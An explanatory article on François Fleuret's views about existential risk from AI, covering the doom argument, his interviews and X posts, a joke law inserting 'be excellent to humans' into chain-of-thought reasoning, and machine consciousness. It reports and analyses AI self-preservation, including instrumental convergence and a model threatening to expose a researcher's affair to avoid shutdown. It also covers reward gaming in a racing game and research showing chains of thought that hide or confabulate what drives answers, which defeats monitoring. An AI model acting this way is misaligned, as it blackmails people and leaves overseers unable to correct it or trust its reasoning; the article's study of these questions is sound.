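# François Fleuret on existential risk from AI

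## Who Fleuret is, what the dispute is about, and what record exists

François Fleuret is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples. He is a full professor at the University of Geneva and a research scientist at Meta. He posts on X as @francoisfleuret. A few of his posts, most from 2026, touch on existential risk from AI, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Researchers in his field disagree widely about that risk, so his profession doesn't indicate his opinion.

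### Career

Fleuret came to machine learning through mathematics and the study of images. He received his doctorate in 2000 from the University of Paris VI and INRIA, France's national research institute for computer science, with a thesis on finding faces in pictures. He then worked in Chicago, at INRIA again, and at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. From 2007 to 2020 he ran the machine learning group at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. He became a full professor at the University of Geneva in July 2020. He has held a joint position at the university and Meta since November 2024, according to his curriculum vitae.

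Fleuret still held his posts at the University of Geneva and Meta in 2026. The university's page *Machine Learning Group* listed him as the group's head in July, and his home page, *François Fleuret*, listed both jobs in September. He holds Geneva's chair of machine learning. At Meta, he is on the Core Learning and Reasoning team of Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). Yann LeCun, the laboratory's founding director, joined Meta in December 2013, according to Fortune (2025).

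Fleuret's research is largely about reducing the computation and the number of examples that learning methods need. Some of it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). In October 2025 he co-authored CWM, an openly available language model for research on writing computer code. Many more people know him as a teacher. His deep learning course at EPFL grew from about 200 students in 2018 to more than 460 in 2021. Fleuret reports in *Biography* that *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, which he published in 2023, had passed 600,000 downloads by July 2024.

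A few of his projects are closer to the subject of AI risk. From 2022 to 2025 he led "Interpretability, safety, and efficiency through representation disentanglement", a project supported by the Hasler Foundation, a Swiss funder of computer science. From 2020 to 2024 he was a co-investigator on a Swiss National Science Foundation grant about "meaningful human control" of security systems. In 2023 he and six colleagues published an experiment that compared how predictable an AI and a human are in the same task. He also spoke at an introductory AI course for members of the Swiss parliament in 2021. This work suggests a working interest in whether people can understand and steer the systems they use. It doesn't show whether he thinks AI will end humanity, since a researcher can want interpretable models (ones whose inner workings people can follow) for reasons unrelated to extinction.

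### The doom argument

People who think an AI catastrophe likely have acquired the name "doomers", which is informal and often hostile. Their case has many versions, but the doom argument, as a common core, has four steps:

1. AI surpasses people in intellectual ability.
2. Its goals differ from theirs.
3. They cannot correct or stop it.
4. Catastrophe follows.

Accepting the first step requires little more than believing that a brain is a kind of machine. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *Superintelligence* that brains are complex machines and that people prove some level of intelligence is possible, so nothing rules out building an AI at least as smart as its makers. He is much more suspicious of anyone who offers a date. The usual account of how AI would go from matching people to far exceeding them comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that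 a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and that this cycle would repeat. One can accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, is possible and still doubt that this cycle would happen.

Doubts about timing have held up poorly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that companies were not close to dangerous capabilities, and that no evidence showed AI agents nearing the level of a normal human technician in AI research. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a year of leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and AI's power to speed up AI research itself. Other doubts are about method. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025, 76% of 475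 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Someone who holds that view may well expect a different approach to succeed.

The second step starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Brookings recounts a small real case in which developers wanted an AI agent to win a racing game but trained it to collect points. It learned to circle, collecting points, and never finished the race.

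Some critics, including LeCun, accept that AI will become smarter than people but not that it would therefore dominate them. In a post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun argued that the debate confuses intelligence with dominance, and that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. The standard reply is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal makes certain intermediate goals useful. A machine that is switched off achieves nothing, so a machine pursuing nearly any goal has a reason to stay on. Similar reasoning applies to gathering resources and protecting its goals from change. On this view, a machine could seek dominance without desiring it for its own sake. Much of the disagreement is about whether real systems will pursue goals single-mindedly enough for that reasoning to apply.

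If it does apply, it also supports the third step, because people who notice that an AI is doing the wrong thing will try to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will have a reason to resist. Swoboda and colleagues add that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could foresee their countermeasures. Evidence that an AI is inclined to resist is easier to find than evidence that it is able to. Brookings cites tests in which an Anthropic model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down, though the model had no power to prevent a shutdown.

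Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" for the objection that people will have many chances to step in before things go wrong. Its weak point may be political. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio observes that a perfectly coordinated humanity would not strictly need to solve the control problem, because it could decline to run risky experiments anywhere. But humanity consists of billions of people in competing countries and companies, so a person might think that an AI laboratory is able to stop a dangerous system and still doubt that all laboratories would do so.

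What the fourth step must show depends on the definition of existential risk. If permanent loss of control counts, as it does in the definition above, then the third step is already an existential catastrophe if it holds permanently. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, which requires a further argument. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offers one based on human fragility. People need a narrow range of physical, chemical and biological conditions, and most possible future states of the Earth lie outside it. An AI that could transform the planet and that nobody could stop would therefore probably push some condition out of range unless people had made a serious effort to prevent that. The paper concedes that without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe, nobody can say how large the risk from a particular system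 is.

Optimists reverse the fourth step of the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning of people who disagree about AI risk, includes speakers who think superintelligent AI is more likely to save humanity from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens than to destroy it. Other speakers expect future generations to include machines or human-machine hybrids. Someone with that view could accept every factual claim in the argument and still not consider the result a disaster.

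The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps hold. A person who gives each step 80% ends at about 41%, and one who gives each 50% ends at about 6%. Most people would consider the second person a sceptic, even though that person hasn't rejected any step outright.

Two common positions fall outside the four steps. One, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation and biased systems. This is a claim about the debate and is consistent with all four steps being true. The other is the fear of what people will do with AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by whether anyone intends the killing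 and, if so, whether it is a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. A person can dismiss rogue machines entirely and still worry about a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Sarcasm about doomers usually doesn't show which step the writer objects to, or whether the writer objects to the argument at all.

### The dispute since 2023

The argument predates the public quarrel; the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a version at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments" and asked whether humanity ought to gamble with its control over its own future. That May, several hundred well-known figures put their names to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which held that "mitigating the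 risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, the statement called only for a ranking of concerns, and a person could sign it while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

The alarm reached far more people in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

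Other well-known figures had given comparable numbers earlier, though for different events. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", which includes outcomes well short of extinction. Axios also notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. Coxon's post appeared on the network that Fleuret uses, and readers there could take the same quip about doom quite differently before and after that September.

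### The record of Fleuret's posts

The surviving record of Fleuret's side of the dispute consists of short posts on X, some posts on Bluesky (a similar, smaller network), and partial copies on other sites. Some of the posts are arguments and others are jokes, including some about a law for AI reasoning and about machine consciousness. Because he mixes the two, a surprising sentence from him is, on its own, weak evidence of what he believes.

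The record is thin, and most of it dates from 2026, so it cannot establish whether Fleuret's opinion changed after 2023. Partial copies of his posts may omit the message he was answering, which can determine what a one-line reply means. The absence of a post on a question is not evidence either way, since he may have addressed it in a post that nobody copied. His colleagues' views are not a reliable guide to his own. LeCun, who worked for the same laboratory, FAIR, rejects the doom argument, but no one has shown that FAIR hires by opinion on extinction, and Bengio and LeCun disagree about it completely even though they helped found the same field. Any claim about what Fleuret believes therefore needs to rest on a dated post of his own.

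## What Fleuret has argued about catastrophe and about belief

Fleuret made his most direct statement about existential risk in French in mid-2023, in an interview for Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023). The interviewer said that many people in AI were speaking of an "existential threat", a danger to humanity's survival, and asked him what they meant. His other serious statements are in a newspaper article, a set of lecture slides, a university magazine and an exchange on X in June 2026. He gives no probability of catastrophe in any of them. It is unknown whether he signed the 2023 open letter or the one-sentence statement on extinction.

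### Whether AI will surpass people

On 11 January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Fleuret published *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, an opinion piece in Le Temps. He wrote that a language model embroiders one word after another with no goal or plan, and that it has no hidden thoughts, since its only mental state is the text it has written so far. But he saw no sign that progress would slow. He expected the technology to automate many white-collar jobs at the least, and he thought people could no longer pretend that some kinds of information processing were out of reach for machines. He concluded that it would be wise to prepare.

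A few months later he took back the claim about plans. He told Nota that experiments he had run showed that a model anticipates later words while it calculates the next one. A model is trained only to predict the next word, but working out where the sentence is going is an efficient way to do that. This is his clearest change of mind documented by two dated statements. It concerns how models work, not how dangerous they are, though it weakens the common reassurance that a system without any plan cannot have a harmful one. Anticipating the end of a sentence is still very far from pursuing a goal for months.

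Fleuret also tested whether ChatGPT could reason, using made-up words so that it could not have read the answer somewhere. In one puzzle, bruixes hunt blozufs. Flurbs are bigger than bruixes and could kill them if angered, but don't usually hunt them. Asked why blozufs stay close to herds of flurbs, ChatGPT suggested that the flurbs protect them. Fleuret said this answer made it difficult to maintain that the program has no capacity for reasoning. But he also wondered whether specialists were slipping into a collective delusion, because people had greeted earlier advances too as the arrival of real intelligence.

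His view had hardly changed by about the end of 2024, when he spoke to Campus, the University of Geneva's magazine, for *Le règne de l'IA*, a set of articles by Monnet and Vos. He used nearly the same puzzle and called what ChatGPT does "quasi-reasoning". He said AI tools work well in situations that resemble their training data but can go badly wrong in others. For example, a self-driving car may fail when it is behind a truck carrying traffic lights.

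He was cautious in both interviews about whether AI could make scientific discoveries. In 2023 he could imagine a chatbot searching the web and citing sources within two years, but he thought that teaching humanity things it doesn't know looked harder. In the later interview he said it would be incredible if an AI given all the science that existed before 1915 came up with something like Einstein's general relativity. But when the interviewer suggested that AI invents nothing, he agreed only up to a point, and mentioned AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess and rediscovered the openings that people play.

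Fleuret accepts that AI surpasses people at particular tasks, and he has named no limit on what it could do. He has not said that it will surpass them in general, or when. Someone more worried than Fleuret could cite his own remark to Nota that, five or ten years earlier, people in the field had thought results like ChatGPT's would need a much more complex approach. If they misjudged that so badly, the critic could argue, their sense of what remains hard deserves little trust. Fleuret's remarks on discovery also predate the leaps in autonomy that Axios described in September 2026.

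### Whether its goals will differ from people's

Nearly all of Fleuret's recorded comments on this subject come from the Nota interview. He said that the AI systems then appearing strongly recalled scenarios, developed over some twenty years, of what might go wrong if programs gained autonomy and reached human-level intelligence. His example was Auto-GPT, a program from March 2023 that takes a goal, acts through the internet and other software, and can write itself new instructions.

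He then explained alignment as the question of whether the goal people wrote down is the one they wanted. He illustrated it with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment he credited to Nick Bostrom (2003). A person told to make as many paperclips as possible would understand the unspoken limits of the request. A computer might take it literally and turn the universe into paperclips, so even a well-meaning AI could do enormous damage.

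It is hard to tell how much of this Fleuret believes. The magazine had asked him to explain other people's worries, and he introduced the central one with "there is this fear". He is plainly speaking for himself only in the remark about the resemblance to old scenarios.

Fleuret then said that existential worries are not really of the Terminator kind, because nobody much believes that an AI will wake up one morning and decide that humanity is bad. The fear, he said, is rather that people will misuse these programs, for propaganda or to drown out a political movement online. He began this passage with "sinon", which here means roughly "apart from that", so he was probably adding misuse to the paperclip problem and dismissing only the Terminator scenario. Dismissing that scenario doesn't refute the second step, because the doom argument doesn't need an AI that comes to hate people.

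A good reply to the remark about the Terminator appears in the same issue of Campus as Fleuret's later interview. Alexandre Pouget, a neuroscientist at Geneva, told Monnet and Vos that armies will eventually give autonomous weapons a "vital instinct", because a machine that values its own life lasts longer on the battlefield. The drive would not have to arise by itself, since engineers would install it on purpose. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats a strong self-preservation goal as a possible source of catastrophe, along with subgoals that an AI develops by itself. Fleuret has not endorsed Pouget's prediction.

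Fleuret's version of the paperclip story also has a weakness, because the disaster depends on the machine misunderstanding what people meant. A chatbot that can work out why blozufs stay near flurbs can probably also work out that nobody wants the universe made into paperclips. The more serious worry is that training could give a system the wrong goal even if it understands what people want.

Fleuret compared training to having billions of monkeys type computer programs at random in the hope that one calculates square roots. You test each program on 9 to see whether it answers 3, then on 81 and 100, and you keep the program that passes. You don't know why it works, but thousands of correct answers give you statistical assurance that it will handle other numbers. If a billion monkeys each submit a program, the chance that any program with an error rate above 1% passes *n* random tests is at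 most 1,000,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one in a thousand at about 2,750 tests.

But this guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Fleuret gave Campus two examples of what can go wrong with other inputs. A program that seems to recognise cats may be recognising sofas with fur on them, because every cat in its training pictures sat on a sofa. Another seems to detect covid in chest X-rays but relies on the hospital's name in the margin, because the serious cases go to that hospital. He called such shortcuts a recurring problem that people have to correct systematically. A system that can learn "sofa" in place of "cat" could presumably also learn a goal that matches the intended one during testing but differs from it elsewhere, though Fleuret has not drawn this inference.

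### Whether people could correct or stop it

No statement by Fleuret has turned up on whether an AI would resist correction or whether people could overcome that resistance. He has often spoken about how well people understand the systems they build, and correction partly depends on that understanding.

In Le Temps, Fleuret called the workings of trained programs essentially incomprehensible and said that this could be a problem. In *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux* (2024), his slides for a course on digital finance law, he described them as only very partially understandable, though researchers have developed many techniques for analysing them. The two descriptions are too similar to count as a change of tone. The slides also showed how fragile image models are, with the example of a model that recognised a Weimaraner dog but classified the picture as a sundial after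 a calculated disturbance to it.

Poor understanding doesn't by itself make a system uncontrollable, since people can unplug a machine without knowing how it works. But they need to know when to unplug it, and someone who accepts the third step would challenge Fleuret on this point. If nobody can read a system's goals from the inside, people can judge it only by its behaviour, and a capable system with a bad goal would have a reason to behave well until interference no longer mattered. Interpretability research might make those goals readable before then. Fleuret listed safety and interpretability among the probable developments of the medium term, which suggests that he expected work on them, but he didn't say that it would be done in time.

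### Whether catastrophe follows

No statement has been found in which Fleuret says whether an AI beyond human control would end in catastrophe. The harms he has chosen to list are less than existential. The last slide of the 2024 course lists legal liability, intellectual property, the automation of white-collar work, declining trust in the media, imbalances between nations and giant corporations, and militarisation with an arms race. Of these, an arms race comes closest to existential risk. The list is weak evidence of his opinion on extinction, because it consists of six bullet points for students of finance law.

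His most confident forecast is about loneliness. In the Campus interview he predicted that people who are somewhat cut off from others would make themselves wonderful virtual friends. A Formula One fan could have companions who know everything about the sport but hide how much they know to avoid humiliating him. Fleuret guaranteed a social problem like that of Japan's *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from society, sometimes for years, and said he was surprised that it got so little attention in public debate. Existential risk doesn't come up in the interview, but the interviewer didn't ask about it, so this is no sign that he had become less worried since 2023.

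Bengio's reply to anyone who leaves the question open is that uncertainty itself calls for precaution unless an argument rules out extreme risks. But deciding how much to give up for the sake of precaution requires at least a rough probability.

Bengio's *FAQ* includes a formula for one:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Condition A must hold first. Either of two developments, B or C, is then enough to create the danger, and D is the event that society's existing defences prevent a catastrophe anyway. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose that B is human misuse and C is an AI with the wrong goals, the two fears that Fleuret described to Nota. With 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 50% for D, the risk is 9%. Ruling out wrong goals would still leave a risk of 5%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the remaining risk depends on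 whether the misuse could be catastrophic. Fleuret's examples, propaganda and disinformation, fall far short of catastrophe.

### The exchange about cults and reason

On 27 June 2026 Fleuret argued about belief on X with Teortaxes, a commentator on AI. Fleuret described cult-like thinking as a surrender of agency. Teortaxes answered that France's devotion to reason may have held it back in the pursuit of AGI. Fleuret replied that reason is a process and not a world view, and that later success cannot justify faith, because nobody has an oracle to consult when choosing. Teortaxes answered that such faith is then a high-risk, high-return bet.

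The post that began the thread has not turned up, so it isn't clear whom Fleuret first had in mind. The word "cult" doesn't settle this, because people use such language against both camps. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called the fixation on AI outsmarting humans "very religious", as Hogg reported in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen, a technology optimist, criticized the opposite camp when he blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). The surviving part of the June exchange is about faith in building AGI and doesn't show Fleuret calling doomers a cult.

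His opening claim is somewhat too broad. Everyone takes many beliefs from other people, and a patient who trusts a surgeon has not surrendered agency in any troubling sense. Unlike a cult member, the patient can withdraw that trust when things go badly. Deliberately committing to a long project is also an exercise of agency, provided that some result would make the person stop.

Teortaxes's example of France is suggestive but weak evidence. Mensch fits it, since he is a French executive who considers talk of AGI religious, and his company is behind its competitor OpenAI. But Mistral and OpenAI also differ in funding, access to computing power and much else, so it's hard to attribute the gap to national philosophy. Mistral also shows that people who doubt the religious view of AGI can still build AI models.

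Teortaxes could have made a better case with the history of neural networks, which Fleuret teaches. In his slides, Fleuret calls the years from 1990 to 2010 the winter of neural networks, after which very large models running on graphics processors took over the field. In Le Temps he cited Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that huge, brute-force learning systems beat cleverer methods designed by people. Researchers who stayed with neural networks through the winter, or who bet on sheer size when specialists expected to need something more elaborate, must have looked unreasonable to many colleagues, but they were right. Their belief didn't rest on faith alone, though, since Yann LeCun's team had a working network in 1989.

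Fleuret's point about oracles is strong against anyone who cites a single triumph. If a thousand groups each stake everything on an idea with a 1% chance of working, about ten will succeed, and each can say afterwards that its faith was justified, although it knew no more than the groups that failed. The point is weaker against a track record. Someone who announces ten unlikely bets in advance and wins seven gives others good reason to take the eleventh seriously. Success can't change whether the original choice was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but it can be evidence that the chooser knew something.

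Fleuret's distinction between reason as a process and reason as a world view answers the charge about France. If French institutions refused every long shot, then on his account they were following a fixed idea of what sounds reasonable, and reasoning would have told them to back a few. But this defence can excuse any failure by reasonable people by saying that they weren't really reasoning. It needs a separate way to tell whether someone is reasoning. Willingness to revise is the obvious candidate, and Fleuret did well by that standard in 2023, when he tested his own published claim that ChatGPT has no plan and took it back.

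Describing faith as a bet concedes most of Fleuret's point. A person who stakes one unit on a 5% chance of winning a hundred expects to get back five, and can say so without believing that the bet will succeed. Faith adds nothing to this calculation. Teortaxes could still reply that faith changes the odds. People who think their project has a 5% chance may not give it ten years of their lives, while people who are certain will, and their effort might be what raises the chance to 5%. A country could then do better with some believers in it, even if none of them is justified in believing. Fleuret's replies don't address this argument, though his remark about agency does suggest that people who are certain have no way of noticing when to quit.

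Fleuret has not applied any of this to predictions of doom, so what follows is inference. His standard would count against someone who expects extinction because everyone they admire expects it. It would not count against Bengio, who starts from uncertainty and multiplies probabilities without needing an oracle. It would also count against optimists who argue that past risks were sensible because no catastrophe has happened yet. The bet that Teortaxes describes is worse when the possible loss is existential. An investor who loses a stake can try again, and the loss falls mostly on someone who agreed to the risk. If building AGI carries even a small chance of permanent catastrophe, a large prize is no longer enough to make the bet a good one, because the loss would fall on everyone and nobody would get a second try.

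## Jokes about a law for AI reasoning and about machine consciousness

In late August 2026 Fleuret jokingly proposed on X an international law that would insert the sentence "In any case, be excellent to humans" after every 256 tokens of a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. Researchers have tested versions of this technique.

### How the law would work

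A language model computes each token from the user's request and all the text so far, adds that token to the text, and repeats. If *x* is the request and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the tokens of the chain of thought, then

*r*ᵢ = LM(*x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

where LM is the model. The software that runs the model can pause this loop, add words of its own and let the model carry on from the longer text. The inserted words then influence every later token, much as the model's own words do.

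Under Fleuret's law, the software would count 256 tokens, add the sentence and start counting again. A chain of 10,000 tokens would have 39 insertions. The sentence is about nine tokens long, so the law would add about 350 tokens, or 3.5%. A chain shorter than 256 tokens would have no insertions.

### Whether inserted text changes what a model does

Text inserted into a model's reasoning can have a large effect on whether it refuses harmful requests. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), researchers began the chain of thought of three openly available models with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." They tested the models on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests without the sentence,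 and adding it raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered almost as many harmless questions as before, but the smallest answered noticeably fewer.

These results suggest that the wording of Fleuret's reminders could work but that they would be poorly timed. It made little difference whether the inserted text used the first person or addressed the model as "you", so a command like "be excellent" might be effective. But text inserted in the middle or near the end had less effect than text at the start, perhaps because a model that has reasoned a long way towards a bad answer is harder to redirect. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) also found that attacks on models succeeded far less often when researchers steered only the first few steps of reasoning. Fleuret's first reminder would come after 256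 tokens, and many of the other 38 might add little.

The closest thing to a test of the law comes from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* They inserted reminders to consider whether a request was harmful. In one version they always inserted a reminder. In another they inserted at most one, and only when the model was very sure of its next token. They measured this by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives each possible next token; a low value means that the model is confident. They chose those moments because models tended to question themselves spontaneously just after entropy had dropped. The results for a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model were:

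| Reminder in the chain of thought | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| At most one, at a confident moment | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The constant reminder made the model safe but much less useful. It refused nearly a third of the harmless requests, and its maths score fell by 8.8 points. (The paper's text gives a loss of 14 points, but that matches its figure for reminders placed in the answer.) Allowing up to four well-timed reminders rather than one raised refusals of harmless requests from 19.2% to 24.4%. A model with 39 reminders might be tiresome to use, although "be excellent to humans" might cause fewer refusals because it isn't a question about danger.

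These experiments concern models that are too willing to help a user with bad intentions. The second step of the doom argument is about a model whose own goals are bad, and a reminder that works on an overly helpful model may not work on a model with bad goals.

### Whether the reasoning shows what drives the answer

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that used almost the reverse of Fleuret's sentence. The researchers asked models to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted reasoning in which the model had to leave out Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. Other insertions gave a reasonable-sounding excuse. The inserted reasoning shaped the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge it.

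A chain of thought can also give a false account of its own origins. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the idea of an antibiotic in the model. Even when they warned the model about the true topic, it reasoned that the user had first said "quark" and then switched to antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned, and it wrote the antibiotic haiku. In other cases the model reversed the order and claimed that the planted topic was the original request, but it still settled on the planted topic.

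An inspector who found all 39 sentences in a chain of thought would know that the company had complied with the law, but not whether the sentences had affected the answer. People who hope to catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning face the same problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that such monitoring assumes that the text faithfully represents how the model reached its answer, and cites growing evidence that it often doesn't.

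### Practical obstacles

"Be excellent to humans" is a very vague instruction, and it doesn't settle what to do when humans want incompatible things. If a user wants help designing a virus, a model can't be excellent both to that user and to everyone who might catch it. When Kim and colleagues had the model write its own reminder for each request, the reminders tended to be ambiguous, and 68% of responses were safe, compared with 90% when the reminders were written in advance.

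Enforcing the law would be even harder. The reminder is in the software around the model, so anyone who downloads an open model could remove it by deleting a few lines of code. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply easily and would be easy to inspect, but the law would not stop a terrorist with a downloaded copy from removing the reminder.

A capable model might also learn to ignore the sentence. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that current models detect such changes with only very modest accuracy, and do about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own. But an identical sentence every 256 tokens is probably much easier to spot than a single edit, and models could learn about a public law from their training data.

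### How far the joke is evidence of belief

Fleuret is not known to have explained the post, so any interpretation rests mostly on its wording, much of which suggests a pure joke. "Be excellent to each other" is the motto of the 1989 comedy film *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*, and the idea of diplomats negotiating a treaty to insert a version of it every 256 tokens is funny. As a power of two, 256 is also the kind of number a programmer would choose.

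The post could also be mocking simple fixes. The law states exactly how often the sentence must appear but is very vague about what it requires, which works as a parody of some regulation. But Fleuret names no law, company or person, so the target could as easily be engineers who expect a well-worded instruction to make a model safe. Someone could make this joke whether they think the danger is imaginary or think it is serious and find the proposed remedies pathetic.

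Some evidence also supports reading the joke as a half-serious wish. Fleuret works on language models and would know that inserted text influences what follows. "In any case" also suits the purpose, because it makes the request to treat people well apply whatever the preceding reasoning has concluded. If he meant it partly in earnest, he presumably thinks that a model's reasoning could lead to something bad for people, which is a much weaker view than expecting extinction.

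A joke is evidence of worry only to the extent that a worried person would be more likely to make it than an unworried one. If a reader starts with a 50% belief that Fleuret worries about AI catastrophe, and a worried Fleuret had a 3% chance of writing this post and an unworried one a 2% chance, the reader should move to 60%. If the chances were equal, the reader should stay at 50%. These figures are invented, but a large gap between the two chances is hard to defend because all three readings fit the post. Fleuret also wrote it before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so it can't be a response to the alarm that followed.

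### Hinton and the large trout

An earlier joke, from 5 June 2026, is easier to interpret. Fleuret jokingly slapped Geoffrey Hinton "with a large trout", a phrase from the 1990s chat program mIRC, which had a command to announce that one user had slapped another with a fish. It was a mild, silly rebuke of absolute belief in any answer to the hard problem, the question of why conscious experience accompanies any physical process.

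That week Hinton had said of current AI models, "I believe they're already conscious." In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he argued that researchers describe a chatbot as "aware" of a test when it plays dumb or asks whether someone is testing it, and that in ordinary speech being aware means being conscious. A year earlier, at Toronto Tech Week, he called language models "quite close" to humans in consciousness, according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. His former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, described them there as "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree."

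Hinton's argument about awareness conflates two kinds of consciousness that the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes. On Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll describes access consciousness as the ability to retrieve information and use it across one's thinking. Phenomenal consciousness is the feeling of experiencing something, which is the part that is hard to explain. A chatbot that detects a test and changes its behaviour has access to the information, but the researchers' use of the word "aware" doesn't show whether it feels anything.

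Hinton could reply that people also judge one another's consciousness by behaviour. According to Big Technology, the writer Ted Chiang answers that the context of an observation matters, as it does with a convincing deepfake. Another person who describes pain has a body like one's own. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of pain and could produce one without feeling any. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of pain, but that doesn't prove the model feels nothing.

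Some people are just as confident that machines are not conscious. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, bases his argument on the requirement that a scientific theory of consciousness be falsifiable and non-trivial. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Hinton by calling language models "interactive fiction", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Fleuret's trout is meant for anyone on either side who is absolutely certain. It may be a little unfair to Hinton, who said "I believe" and may have some doubt.

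The post is consistent with Fleuret's serious writing. In *Strange Minds*, Fleuret (2023) asks of a language model "Does it think?" and leaves the question open. He compares the difficulty of imagining its early reasoning to that of imagining an insect's or a goldfish's, and he warns readers against picturing it as a human. He also defended reason against faith in the exchange about cults three weeks after the trout post. The post is therefore fairly good evidence that he distrusts certainty about machine consciousness.

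### Why consciousness doesn't settle the question of catastrophe

Readers could easily mistake the trout for a slap at Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction too, and some accounts add to the confusion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* suggests that extinction may be closer than people think "because Hinton believes AI may already be conscious." Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency "deflates" if Hinton is wrong about AI being a new kind of being.

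Whether an AI is conscious doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. The doom argument depends on what an AI can do, which goals it pursues and whether people can stop it. A machine with no conscious experience could meet every condition in that argument, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without enjoying it. A conscious machine could be weak, friendly or easy to switch off.

Hinton's own warning doesn't depend on machines being conscious either, though he talks of "beings". He told a New York audience that competition between bands of chimps had favoured loyalty within a group and cruelty to outsiders, and that companies racing to build the smartest AI would likewise produce systems that aren't nice to people. The comparison is loose, because companies also compete to please customers, who don't want a hostile product, but that objection applies whether or not the machines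 are conscious. Hinton has also said he seldom talks about consciousness because it puts people off his safety messages.

Beliefs about consciousness could still affect the risk indirectly. Big Technology expects that people who see chatbots as self-aware may start to campaign for their rights. Someone who thinks a model can suffer might hesitate to shut it down, which would make a dangerous system harder to stop even if it felt nothing.
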